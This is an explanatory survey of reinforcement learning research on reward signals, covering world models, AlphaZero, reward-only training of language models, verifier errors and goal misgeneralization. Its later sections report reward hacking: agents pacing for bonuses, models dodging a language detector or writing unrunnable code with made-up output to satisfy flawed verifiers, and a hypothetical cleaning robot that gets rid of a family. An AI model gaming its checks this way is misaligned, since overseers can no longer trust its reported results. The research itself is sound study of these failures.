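In reinforcement learning, a network's targets keep changing as the agent's behaviour and estimates change. Lyle and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, found that networks trained on a long series of targets can become slower to fit new ones, a problem they call capacity loss. They observed it in a range of agents and environments, and found it most harmful when rewards were sparse.

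One remedy gives the network extra outputs and trains them to stay close to their initial values, so the representation has to keep enough variety to reproduce them. This significantly improved results in sparse-reward games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must complete a long series of moves before scoring. The extra outputs contain no information about the game, so the improvement suggests that the agent's difficulty came partly from the condition of its network, not only from how rarely it found a reward.

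Another approach is to get more out of the few rewards the agent finds. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016) introduced UNREAL, a DeepMind agent that learns several extra tasks alongside the main one. In the reward-prediction task, the network takes three consecutive frames from a store of past experience and predicts the next reward. The algorithm picks the examples so that half of them lead to a reward, however rare rewards are in the game. The task uses the same encoder as the policy, so the encoder has to learn what the moments before a reward look like.

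As *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out, these extra tasks shape the features and don't directly affect the policy. This makes them safer than a poorly chosen bonus, which an agent might earn by pacing back and forth. But the agent learns nothing useful from predicting rewards until it has found one. UNREAL also has a task that doesn't need the game's rewards, in which extra outputs learn which actions change the screen pixels the most.

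Schrittwieser and colleagues list UNREAL's Atari scores as a median of 250% and a mean of 880% of a human tester's, after 250 million frames per game with settings tuned for each game. The 2018 survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that UNREAL improved on A3C, the agent it builds on. It's unclear from these scores how much reward prediction contributed, because UNREAL combines it with two other extra tasks.

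### Features from reward or from observations

Unlike the earlier evidence, an experiment with an agent called Dreamer suggests that reward is not the main source of features. Dreamer learns a world model that reconstructs the observation and predicts the next representation, the reward and whether the episode will continue. It then trains its policy on sequences that the world model generates, without needing the real environment for each step.

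Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, tested which of these predictions shapes the features DreamerV3 learns. In one condition, they stopped errors in predicted rewards and values from adjusting the representation, and in the other they stopped reconstruction errors from doing so. Across 14 tasks, they found that performance depended "predominantly" on reconstruction. The earlier preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), adds that reward and value errors further improved performance on some of the tasks.

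They show the size of these effects only as curves, but *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) gives figures for a similar test of the second version, DreamerV2, on 55 Atari games. A median score of 1 equals a professional human player:

| What adjusts the representation | Median score | Games worse than full version | Games better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (full version) | 1.64 | – | – |
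| Everything except reward errors | 1.68 | 22 | 15 |
| Everything except image errors | 0.04 | 51 | 3 |

The remaining games were ties, meaning the scores were within 5% of each other. The agent could hardly play without image errors. Removing reward errors barely changed its median score but lowered its mean from 11.33 to 6.18. A few games with enormous scores dominate the mean, so the median and the counts are more informative.

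This is strong evidence that an agent can learn most of its features without the reward. It doesn't show that the reward was unimportant, because the experiment blocked only one of its effects. The reward predictor still learned from rewards, and the policy still learned to seek them. The reward also influenced the features indirectly by determining what the agent saw. An agent that learns to reach the second level of a game collects images of that level, and its world model learns from them.

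The experiment shows how much Dreamer depends on reconstruction, not that reward-based training can't produce good features. With image errors blocked, DreamerV2's representation could learn only from predicting rewards, episode endings and its own next state. Even in the full version, errors in the value estimates never reached it. MuZero also learns from predicting values and policies several steps ahead, and it plays well without reconstructing its observations. The 2023 preprint lists median Atari scores of 830% for DreamerV3 and 693% for MuZero, both after 200 million frames. The two agents differ in many other ways, but the gap between them is much smaller than DreamerV2's drop from 1.64 to 0.04 when image errors were blocked.

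Whether reconstructing the screen teaches useful features also depends on the task. In most Atari games it does, because much of what moves on the screen affects the score. Video Pinball is an exception. DreamerV2 did worse there than the agents it was compared with, and its developers suspect this is because the ball is a single pixel. The whole game depends on the ball, but a reconstruction that leaves it out gets only one of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 by 64 image wrong.

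The robots in front of videos show the opposite problem, where reconstruction emphasises large details that don't matter. It is less clear how much distraction reconstruction can tolerate. On ProcGen, a set of games with visual distractions, DreamerV3 scored 66.0, slightly above the 64.9 of a specialised agent that doesn't reconstruct images. However, the preprint's figure for DreamerV3 comes from a single training run.

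### Learning features before the reward

In more recent work, agents do more of their learning before they receive any reward. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, introduce Dreamer 4, which learns a world model of the video game Minecraft from recordings and then trains its policy inside that model. They report that it is the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game from recorded data alone. According to the abstract, the world model learns what actions do from only a small amount of data and gets most of its knowledge from unlabelled videos. Language models similarly learn to predict text before they are trained with rewards.

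Here the reward mostly selects among features that the model already has. A designer can change the reward without teaching the agent the whole environment again, as long as the model kept the features the new reward depends on. A large model trained on varied video probably keeps far more information than MuZero's training requires, but it could still miss a detail as small as the pinball.

Other researchers try to drop irrelevant detail without relying on the reward alone. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) bases the distance between states on what the agent can control. In the painted corridor, such a representation would keep the agent's position and drop the colour of the walls, even if every reward were zero. It could also drop things that matter but the agent can't control, such as the weather on a delivery route.

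*JEPA-Bisim* (2026) starts from a model that predicts future representations instead of pixels. These representations typically still contain visual details that are irrelevant to control, so the method adds a second encoder, trained with a bisimulation objective to place situations that are equivalent for control close together. The first encoder learns broadly from the observations, and the bisimulation objective determines which of its distinctions the planner uses.

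## How much an agent can learn from reward alone

In the Dreamer experiments, the agent learned its features mostly from reconstructing images and less from reward. Silver and colleagues propose that an agent maximising only reward in a rich enough environment would need perception, knowledge, planning, language and social skill to do it well. The Dreamer results don't contradict this broader claim, because it concerns what an agent tries to achieve, not which signals train its network.

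### The reward-is-enough hypothesis

Silver and colleagues illustrate the argument with a squirrel whose only reward is for avoiding hunger. To eat well all year, it has to recognise good nuts, carry them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Each ability increases the reward, so a squirrel that maximises its reward must have them all. Researchers often give each ability its own objective, such as labelling pictures correctly for perception. Silver and colleagues argue that a single reward better explains why an animal has these abilities and how they fit together.

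The argument depends heavily on a rich environment. In the five-cell corridor, the best policy is to move right every time, which an agent can do without seeing or remembering anything. An agent delivering a parcel for the same 10 points in a real city would have to find an address and cross roads safely.

The choice of reward may have little effect on how capable an agent becomes. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as it can, it might need to understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry stone and set up a company. If they are right, we could infer little about an agent's goal from its abilities, and a badly chosen reward could produce an agent as capable as a well-chosen one.

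"Reward is Enough" also conjectures that agents which learn by trial and error will in practice acquire the abilities associated with intelligence. It doesn't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and it accepts that learning fails in some artificial environments. It also accepts that some knowledge has to come before experience, since a newborn gazelle must run from a lion before it can learn about lions. The agent may learn from other signals too, such as errors in predicting its observations, because "enough" means only that it needs no objective other than reward.

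None of this depends on Sutton's reward hypothesis, which says that every goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward. Even if no reward can make a robot play a different tune in each of two rooms, collecting pebbles for reward might still require intelligence.

### Whether the hypothesis can be tested

In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) objects that people can always rescue the hypothesis that reward is enough by adding rewards after the fact. He argues that a typical innovator can expect little or no gain, so anyone who explains innovation by reward has to add something like "calling" or "personal fulfilment". With enough of these additions, the hypothesis can explain any behaviour, so it predicts nothing.

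Silver and colleagues agree that someone can always write a reward for a chosen behaviour, but say their claim is stronger because the abilities should arise from simple rewards that nobody wrote to produce them. Researchers can test that by fixing the reward before training and then looking for the abilities. If an ability fails to appear, though, a defender can say that the environment didn't demand it or that the agent was bad at maximising reward. This makes the general hypothesis very hard to refute, but individual cases can still support or weaken the conjecture about learning agents.

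Glukhov's other main objection concerns Silver and colleagues' example of a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. They expect it to learn to handle utensils and to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that it might destroy the utensils and get rid of the family. He concludes that the designer has to supply constraints in advance, because nobody can let a robot discover by trial and error that it must not kill.

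This is a good reason not to build that robot, but it is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, because a robot able to get rid of a family would also need perception and planning. The example does show that an agent can earn a high reward without the particular abilities its designer has in mind, since a robot that removes the children doesn't need to be good at persuading them.

### What AlphaZero learned about chess

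Silver and colleagues' main example is AlphaZero, which was rewarded only at the end of each game. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examined whether AlphaZero's network had learned concepts that human players use.

McGrath and colleagues took positions from human chess games and calculated the value of each concept, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish, a conventional chess program whose developers had written formulas for them. The researchers then fed the same positions into AlphaZero's network and recorded its activations, the 16,384 numbers that each of its 20 layers outputs. For each concept and layer, they fitted a linear formula, called a probe, that predicts the concept from a small share of these numbers. They repeated this with versions of the network saved at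 different points in a million training steps.

A probe that predicts well on new positions scores close to 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. For Stockfish's overall assessment of a position, the score rose from very low early in training to above 0.75 by step 64,000. Many other concepts also became easier to predict from about step 32,000.

McGrath and colleagues also measured how well the concepts predicted AlphaZero's own value estimates, and followed its choice of opening moves:

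| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| From about 16,000 | The value estimates begin to reflect material, the pieces each side has |
| From about 32,000 | They also reflect king safety, threats and how freely the pieces can move |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network comes to prefer standard openings |
| By about 128,000 | The implied values of the pieces approach the ones in chess books |

Before seeing these measurements, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik studied games between successive versions and reached similar conclusions. He judged that the version from step 16,000 had a crude grasp of material, that the version from step 32,000 had a solid one, and that the main improvement by step 64,000 was in king safety.

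The reward carries information about pieces and kings only through the game's result, so the probe findings are good evidence that a sparse reward can lead an agent to learn concepts nobody specified. However, the probes show only a correlation. As McGrath and colleagues point out, the network might represent something that usually accompanies a concept, and the probes don't show that it uses the concept to choose moves. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard to predict at any stage.

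Probes for human concepts also can't find knowledge that humans lack. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games, and tests whether four leading grandmasters could understand and apply new concepts from its network.

Networks trained on the same reward can learn to play differently. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs that differed only in their random starting points. After the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, two of the trained networks played the Berlin defence with probabilities of 93% and 89%. The other two gave it less than 8% and strongly preferred a different reply. The two replies are about equally good in chess theory, so the reward did little to favour one over the other.

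### What AlphaZero had besides the reward

Another objection to the hypothesis is that the environment and the designer's choices account for most of what an agent learns. AlphaZero had the rules of chess, a search procedure that used them to look ahead, and a network suited to a board. Because it played against itself, its opponent improved as it did.

The search let the network learn much more from a sparse reward. The result of a game is a win, a draw or a loss, which carries at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits of information. But the search also produced a probability for each move in every position, and the network learned to predict these probabilities as well as the result, so it had a detailed target for each position.

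The rules determined what each move led to, but the reward was still the only source of information about which results were good. If the designers had swapped the rewards for winning and losing, the same rules and search would have trained a program to lose. Some of the built-in knowledge was unnecessary, since MuZero later matched AlphaZero at chess without being given the rules.

Silver and colleagues can accept most of this because their hypothesis is about what a rich environment demands of an agent. The objection is stronger against anyone who takes "enough" as instructions for building one. Someone who copied AlphaZero's reward but left out the search and self-play would probably end up with a much weaker player.

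### Rewarding a language model for correct answers

A language model starts reinforcement learning with far more prior knowledge than AlphaZero had. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It started with a base model, a network that has only learned to predict text, and applied reinforcement learning without first showing the model worked solutions. Programs could check both parts of the reward, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning in the required format.

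DeepSeek reported that the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers also became longer, and it began to recheck earlier steps and try other approaches, although it wasn't directly rewarded for doing either.

These results seemed to show a model acquiring new abilities from reward. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of training instead mostly makes a model more reliable at using abilities it already has.

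They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of its attempts and never solves B:

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
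|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better if it has only one attempt, but the base model can solve more of the problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and questions about images. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved fewer problems than its trained version when each had one attempt per problem, but about 9 percentage points more when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 attempts fell.

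Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, since wrong reasoning sometimes leads to the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model and the trained model had each solved 25 such problems. The base model used sound reasoning at least once on 24 of its problems, and the trained model did so on 23. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because an answer has to pass every test.

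Their broader claim is that the base models could already produce the reasoning in the trained models' answers. The direct evidence for this is more limited. They measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, but for only two AIME problems. They also found that the base model could solve almost all the AIME problems that the trained model could.

### Why this training sharpens old abilities

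Yue and colleagues' result fits the way the update works. Because a group of attempts that all fail produces no update, the algorithm can reinforce only solutions that the model already finds now and then. Meanwhile, every success makes similar answers more likely and leaves less probability for others. (Some models have even improved with random rewards, which suggests how much can come from the base model.)

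Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's answers, doesn't have this limit. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a successor to R1-Zero. It beat its base model at every number of attempts.

Reward can teach an agent something new. AlphaZero began with random moves and became stronger than any human, although its untrained network would have been very unlikely to produce a grandmaster's game in 256 attempts. As it improved, it faced better opponents and positions it had never seen, which gave it new successes to learn from. A language model that trains on a fixed set of problems has fewer chances to find new successes.

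A curriculum, which orders problems from easy to hard, might help when reward is too rare to learn from. Suppose a problem requires three tricks in a row, and the base model finds each one independently with a probability of 1%. It would solve the whole problem once in a million attempts, so training on that problem alone would almost never produce a reward. But it would succeed once in a hundred attempts on a problem that needs only one of the tricks, which is often enough for training to begin. If practice on such problems raised the probability of finding each trick to 50%, the model would solve the original problem in 12.5% of attempts.

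*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a reply to Yue and colleagues, claims that training with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. The STRIDE paper discussed earlier also reported progress on problems its model had never solved, but STRIDE gave the model written criticism as well as rewards.

Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the base model. In their experiments, increasing the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 helped slightly. Their main comparisons also used models with at most 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion.

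Even if training only sharpens existing abilities, the improvement can be valuable, because a model that is right once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which answer is correct. Before training, it helps to measure the base model's success over many attempts. If it never succeeds, rewarding correct answers probably won't be enough without easier problems, hints or examples.

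### Putting the reward in the prompt

So far the reward has changed the agent's parameters, and the agent has not needed to observe it. A language model can also receive its rewards as text. In *Reward Is Enough: LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) let a model attempt a task repeatedly, each time adding its earlier answers and their rewards to the prompt. The reward is then an observation, and because the model's parameters stay fixed, any improvement has to come from how it processes the prompt.

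One task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The model, GPT-4.1, scored each step of its own answers from 0 to 3, according to how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. It received alternating instructions to give an answer unlike the earlier ones and to give the best answer based on those with the highest rewards.

| Method | Problems solved within 50 attempts |
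|---|---|
| Earlier answers and rewards in the prompt | 90% |
| Separate attempts, with a correct checker choosing the best | 49% |
| Revising answers after written self-criticism | 47% |

The model solved many problems that it had failed to solve in separate attempts. It produced the rewards itself, so they added no outside information about the right answer. Song and colleagues found that asking for different answers without showing any rewards worked significantly worse, so seeing old answers and avoiding them could explain only part of the gain.

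Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested the effect of the reward more directly by keeping the earlier answers in the prompt but reversing the rewards, replacing them with random ones or removing them. On two programming benchmarks and a text simulation of science experiments, a 9-billion-parameter model improved almost as much with false or missing rewards as with true ones. With reversed rewards, it did slightly worse on the programming tasks, but still much better than with no earlier answers in the prompt.

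In another test, Kwon and colleagues gave six models identical earlier answers and varied only the rewards. Of 360 combinations of model and problem, 213 showed no improvement, 133 improved but did at least as well with random or reversed rewards, and only 14 improved most with true rewards. This count probably understates how much the models used the rewards. If a model solves a problem perfectly with true, random and reversed rewards, they count the tie as evidence that the true reward made no difference.

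The measurements of copying are more informative. When the prompt showed the model's best earlier program with its true reward, the model reproduced that program in 3.0% of its new answers. Labelling the program as the worst lowered the rate to 1.6%, while moving it to the end of the list with its true reward raised the rate to 13.2%. The model responded to the reward in the right direction, but the order of the examples mattered much more.

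Differences between the two experiments could explain the disagreement. Kwon and colleagues showed at most ten earlier answers, while Song and colleagues included as many as would fit and found that keeping only the last three hurt performance. Kwon and colleagues also used smaller or mid-range models, and acknowledge testing none with more than 100 billion parameters. A developer who relies on rewards in the prompt can repeat their test by reversing the rewards. If the agent improves just as much, it is learning from the examples and not from their scores.

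### When competence requires a world model

Under the reward-is-enough hypothesis, an agent needs knowledge to maximize reward in a rich environment, but the hypothesis doesn't specify which knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a more precise result. Its theorem applies to agents that take a goal as input and can fully observe their environment. If such an agent performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals, its policy must contain an accurate model of how the environment responds to actions.

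The proof works because the agent's choices between goals reveal what it expects to happen. Suppose a robot is about to attempt ten steps on a slippery floor, and each succeeds with a fixed probability that the experimenter doesn't know. The experimenter gives it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- switch on a green lamp first, and then have at most six steps succeed;
- switch on a red lamp first, and then have more than six succeed.

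The robot can't influence the floor, so it does best by choosing the more likely result. If the true probability is 0.7, the chance of at most six successes in ten steps is 35%, and a competent robot chooses red. If the experimenter raises the limit to seven, the chance rises to 62%, and the robot chooses green. The experimenter can infer from this switch that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred steps instead of ten, the range narrows to about 0.69 to 0.70.

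The experimenter could repeat this for other actions and places to build a simulator from the robot's choices alone. A less competent robot might choose wrongly when the odds are nearly even, making the estimates less exact. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't observe everything, and shows that even less general agents contain enough information for a model.

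The theorem shows that someone could recover the agent's model from what the agent does when given different goals, but not that the agent plans with this model or that any part of its network looks like one.

An agent with one goal may need to know much less about its environment. In the corridor, an agent that always moves right behaves the same whether the cell on the far left contains a coin, a wall or a trapdoor. Nobody could tell from its policy which of these is there, and the agent doesn't need to know. Excellent performance on one reward therefore doesn't prove that an agent has a general model of its environment.

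Silver and colleagues would reply that one goal in a rich environment contains many smaller ones. A robot that has to keep its battery charged for years may need to open doors, find sockets and ask for help, so it plausibly knows a lot about its surroundings. The theorem still doesn't apply to it directly. The robot may handle these subgoals only when they help it recharge, and may have no way of accepting a different goal. Designers have more reason to expect an agent to learn how its environment works in general if they train it on many varied goals rather than one.

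## How accurate a reward signal must be and how to measure it

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the agent receives the rewards its designer intended. Real rewards contain errors, because sensors fail, raters disagree and checking programs reject correct answers. Some errors only slow learning, while others teach the agent a different task, and the error rate alone isn't enough to predict which will happen.

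### Where rewards come from

A hand-written reward function applies the same rule every time, so it repeats its mistakes. It typically leaves something out or weights outcomes badly, as with the driving rewards that gave a higher return to a car that crashed than to one that stayed parked. If it uses a sensor reading, the sensor's errors also affect the reward.

Human raters disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves, which adds random error. They may also share a bias, such as preferring longer or more flattering answers. Since people are too slow to rate every training attempt, developers usually collect comparisons and fit a reward model $r$ to them. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

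$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

so if $A$'s reward is higher by 2, people should prefer it about 88% of the time. The reward model picks up the raters' shared biases and makes further errors on answers unlike the ones they compared. Such answers become more common as training changes the policy.

Verifiers are fast and consistent, but they check only part of what the designer wants. Unit tests run a program on only a few inputs, and a proof checker accepts a valid proof even if the formal statement mistranslates the original problem.

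A reward can also come from measured consequences in the environment, such as a user's heart rate for a fitness goal or exam results for a language course. David Silver and Richard Sutton argued for such "grounded" rewards in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. If a rater instead judges plans before anyone carries them out, the agent can't discover a good plan that the rater underestimates. People can still supply a grounded reward, for example by reporting whether a cake tasted good.

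Grounded rewards avoid errors in the rater's predictions but have other problems. An exam result arrives months after the teaching and depends on many other things, and heart rate is only one part of health. Silver and Sutton suggest using feedback from users to adjust which measurements count towards the reward, so the reward again depends partly on human judgement.

### How often verifiers are wrong

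A verifier can accept a wrong answer, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such errors in the training of language models. Their figures include:

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language-model judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
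| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on separate test sets | 2.0% | 39.2% |

Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. How often they do this depends heavily on their settings. One audit rewrote reference answers from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in mathematically equivalent forms. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites.

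Unit tests tend to accept some incorrect programs. When researchers gave HumanEval, a programming benchmark, 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%. But tests written by a language model often rejected correct repairs. Language-model judges mostly err by accepting bad responses, and some have approved a response consisting of a single colon.

### Random errors

Suppose each attempt should earn 0 or 1, but the grader flips the reward with probability $p$, whatever the attempt looks like. If the true average reward is $m$, the observed average is

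$$(1-p)m + p(1-m) = p + (1-2p)m$$

When $p$ is below one half, the multiplier $1-2p$ is positive, so a strategy with a higher true average also has a higher observed one. The flips shrink the gap between strategies, and the designer needs more attempts to detect it. For strategies that succeed 60% and 50% of the time:

| Chance of a flip | Observed averages | Attempts needed, relative to no flips |
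|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 and 0.50 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.56 and 0.50 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 0.52 and 0.50 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.51 and 0.50 | 102 |

If the verifier accepts wrong answers at a rate $\rho^+$ and rejects correct ones at a rate $\rho^-$, the observed average becomes

$$\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,m$$

The multiplier, often called $J$, has to be positive. At zero the reward carries no information, and below zero it favours the worse strategy.

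This result assumes one reward per attempt. If errors occur at every step, the first term acts as a per-step bonus, which favours long episodes. In the corridor, suppose a delivery gives a reward of 1, every other move gives 0 and the discount factor is 0.9. If each step's reward has a 20% chance of being flipped, the expected return is $0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.81 \times 0.8 = 1.03$ for a delivery and $0.2/(1-0.9) = 2$ for pacing between cells 2 and 3 forever. Any flip rate above about 9% makes pacing better than delivering.

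Even with one reward per attempt, making up for flipped rewards can take much more data. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 when 40% of the training questions had flipped rewards, compared with 75.85% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, where the formula predicts only slower learning. In another study, with a fixed training budget and no limit on the size of updates, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

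Part of the drop in performance may come from questions the model can't yet answer. If eight attempts at a question all fail, correct rewards produce no update. But if each reward has an independent 10% chance of being flipped, 57% of such groups contain at least one false success, which the algorithm reinforces. Flipping all eight rewards together avoids this because they remain equal. This fits results in the survey, where flipping the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, but flipping them for 10% of individual attempts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7.

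### Systematic errors

An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the attempt. If a grader flips 20% of its verdicts at random, a strategy that succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.56 and one that never succeeds scores 0.20, so the better strategy still ranks first. If the grader instead makes no mistakes about the first strategy but accepts the useless one 70% of the time, the scores are 0.60 and 0.70, and the useless strategy ranks first.

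More data makes the agent more certain of this wrong ranking. The average error rate is also a poor way to detect the problem. If the agent initially uses the useless strategy in 1% of attempts, this grader is wrong only 0.7% of the time, far less often than the grader with random flips.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by adding errors to a perfect verifier. They trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With the perfect verifier, both models improved from about 20% correct answers to about 90%.

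| Error built into the verifier | What happened to true performance |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Rose more slowly, to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rose more slowly, to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Rose much more slowly |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Stopped improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stopped improving too early |
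| Accepts anything containing "python" | Fell almost to zero |

The models could learn to get around false negatives. When the verifier rejected answers in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to confuse the language detector with repeated words. False positives did lasting damage because, by about step 50, nearly every approximate answer earned a reward, which left almost no differences in reward to learn from.

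The two trigger words had different effects because they accompanied different behavior. Models trained with "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly correct reasoning. Those trained with "python" wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage. They calculate how much better or worse than average each of the starting model's answers containing the trigger is under correct rewards, then average the results. Frequent triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while frequent ones with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear during training.

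A verifier that initially makes fewer errors can also do more harm. In one run, the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one, and in another it accepted only those on one side. The one-sided verifier made fewer mistakes at the start but gave worse results, probably because it trained the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Using the perfect verifier on one step in ten mostly eliminated the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. The experiment used one simple task and artificial errors, so these proportions may not carry over to other tasks, but it shows why false positives and false negatives need separate measurements.

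### A bound on the damage

A limit on the error in every reward also limits the error in every value. If no reward is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the discounted errors add up to at most

$$\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \cdots = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 per step can change a policy's value by up to 1, and an error of 0.1 can change it by up to 10. An agent that finds the best policy for the wrong reward can lose up to twice this amount, because the errors may make its policy look better and the truly best policy look worse.

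In version A of the corridor with a discount factor of 0.9, delivering is worth 7.1 more than the next-best fixed policy, taking the coin. The agent will still deliver if $2\varepsilon/(1-0.9)$ is below 7.1, which allows reward errors of up to about 0.35. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gap is 8.8 and the limit drops to about 0.044. Larger errors can still be harmless. For example, adding the same constant to every reward in a never-ending task doesn't change which policy is best, but the bound counts it as an error.

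The bound depends on the largest error on any step the agent could take, but a test set usually gives only the average error. A reward model that is right on 99% of steps and too high by 1 on the rest has an average error of 0.01. If the agent can repeat one of those faulty steps forever, it can collect up to 100 in excess discounted reward at a discount factor of 0.99. Using the average error instead would give an estimate of 1.

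### When a correct reward fits two goals

A reward can be right in every training episode and still leave the goal ambiguous. If a parcel is always at the right-hand end of a corridor during training, an agent earns the same rewards whether it learns to reach the parcel or to keep going right, so a more accurate signal can't distinguish the two goals.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles. The agent saw only the screen. It received a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which ended the level, and 0 for everything else. In the 100,000 computer-generated training levels, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles well, but it generally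 ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The agent's success rate at collecting coins understates this failure, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent's small advantage may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava.

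Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. When they made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the network's value estimates were highest just before the wall. The policy and the value estimate had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards.

Varying the coin's position removed much of the ambiguity. Placing it randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved how well the agent pursued it, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could then find them anywhere. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, however, the agent learned to go to the upper right corner instead of to a piece of cheese, and it kept doing so until the cheese's position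 varied over quite a large area.

A designer therefore has to identify the features that coincide with success and separate them in some training episodes, which is hard to do completely. In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line, and its rewards did not determine whether colour or shape mattered. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

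### When wrong rewards improve a model

Rising test scores don't always mean that a reward is accurate. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with several deliberately poor rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
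| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by the same coin toss barely helped models from the Llama and OLMo families, and some got worse. On the 2025 AIME competition, whose problems were newer than the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage even for Qwen.

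Shao and colleagues argue that training strengthened a habit the model already had. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python code, although it could not run it. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% or 35% for answers without code (the paper gives both figures). After training with any of the poor rewards, about 90% or more of the answers contained code. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15.0 points without any training, but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6.

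Shao and colleagues point to clipping to explain how random rewards could strengthen a particular habit, when they should push the model in all directions equally. Clipping is a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, while a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1. This gives common habits an advantage. When the researchers removed clipping, the steady improvement disappeared and results went up or down by chance. The original abstract left the exact mechanism to future work, while the February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation.

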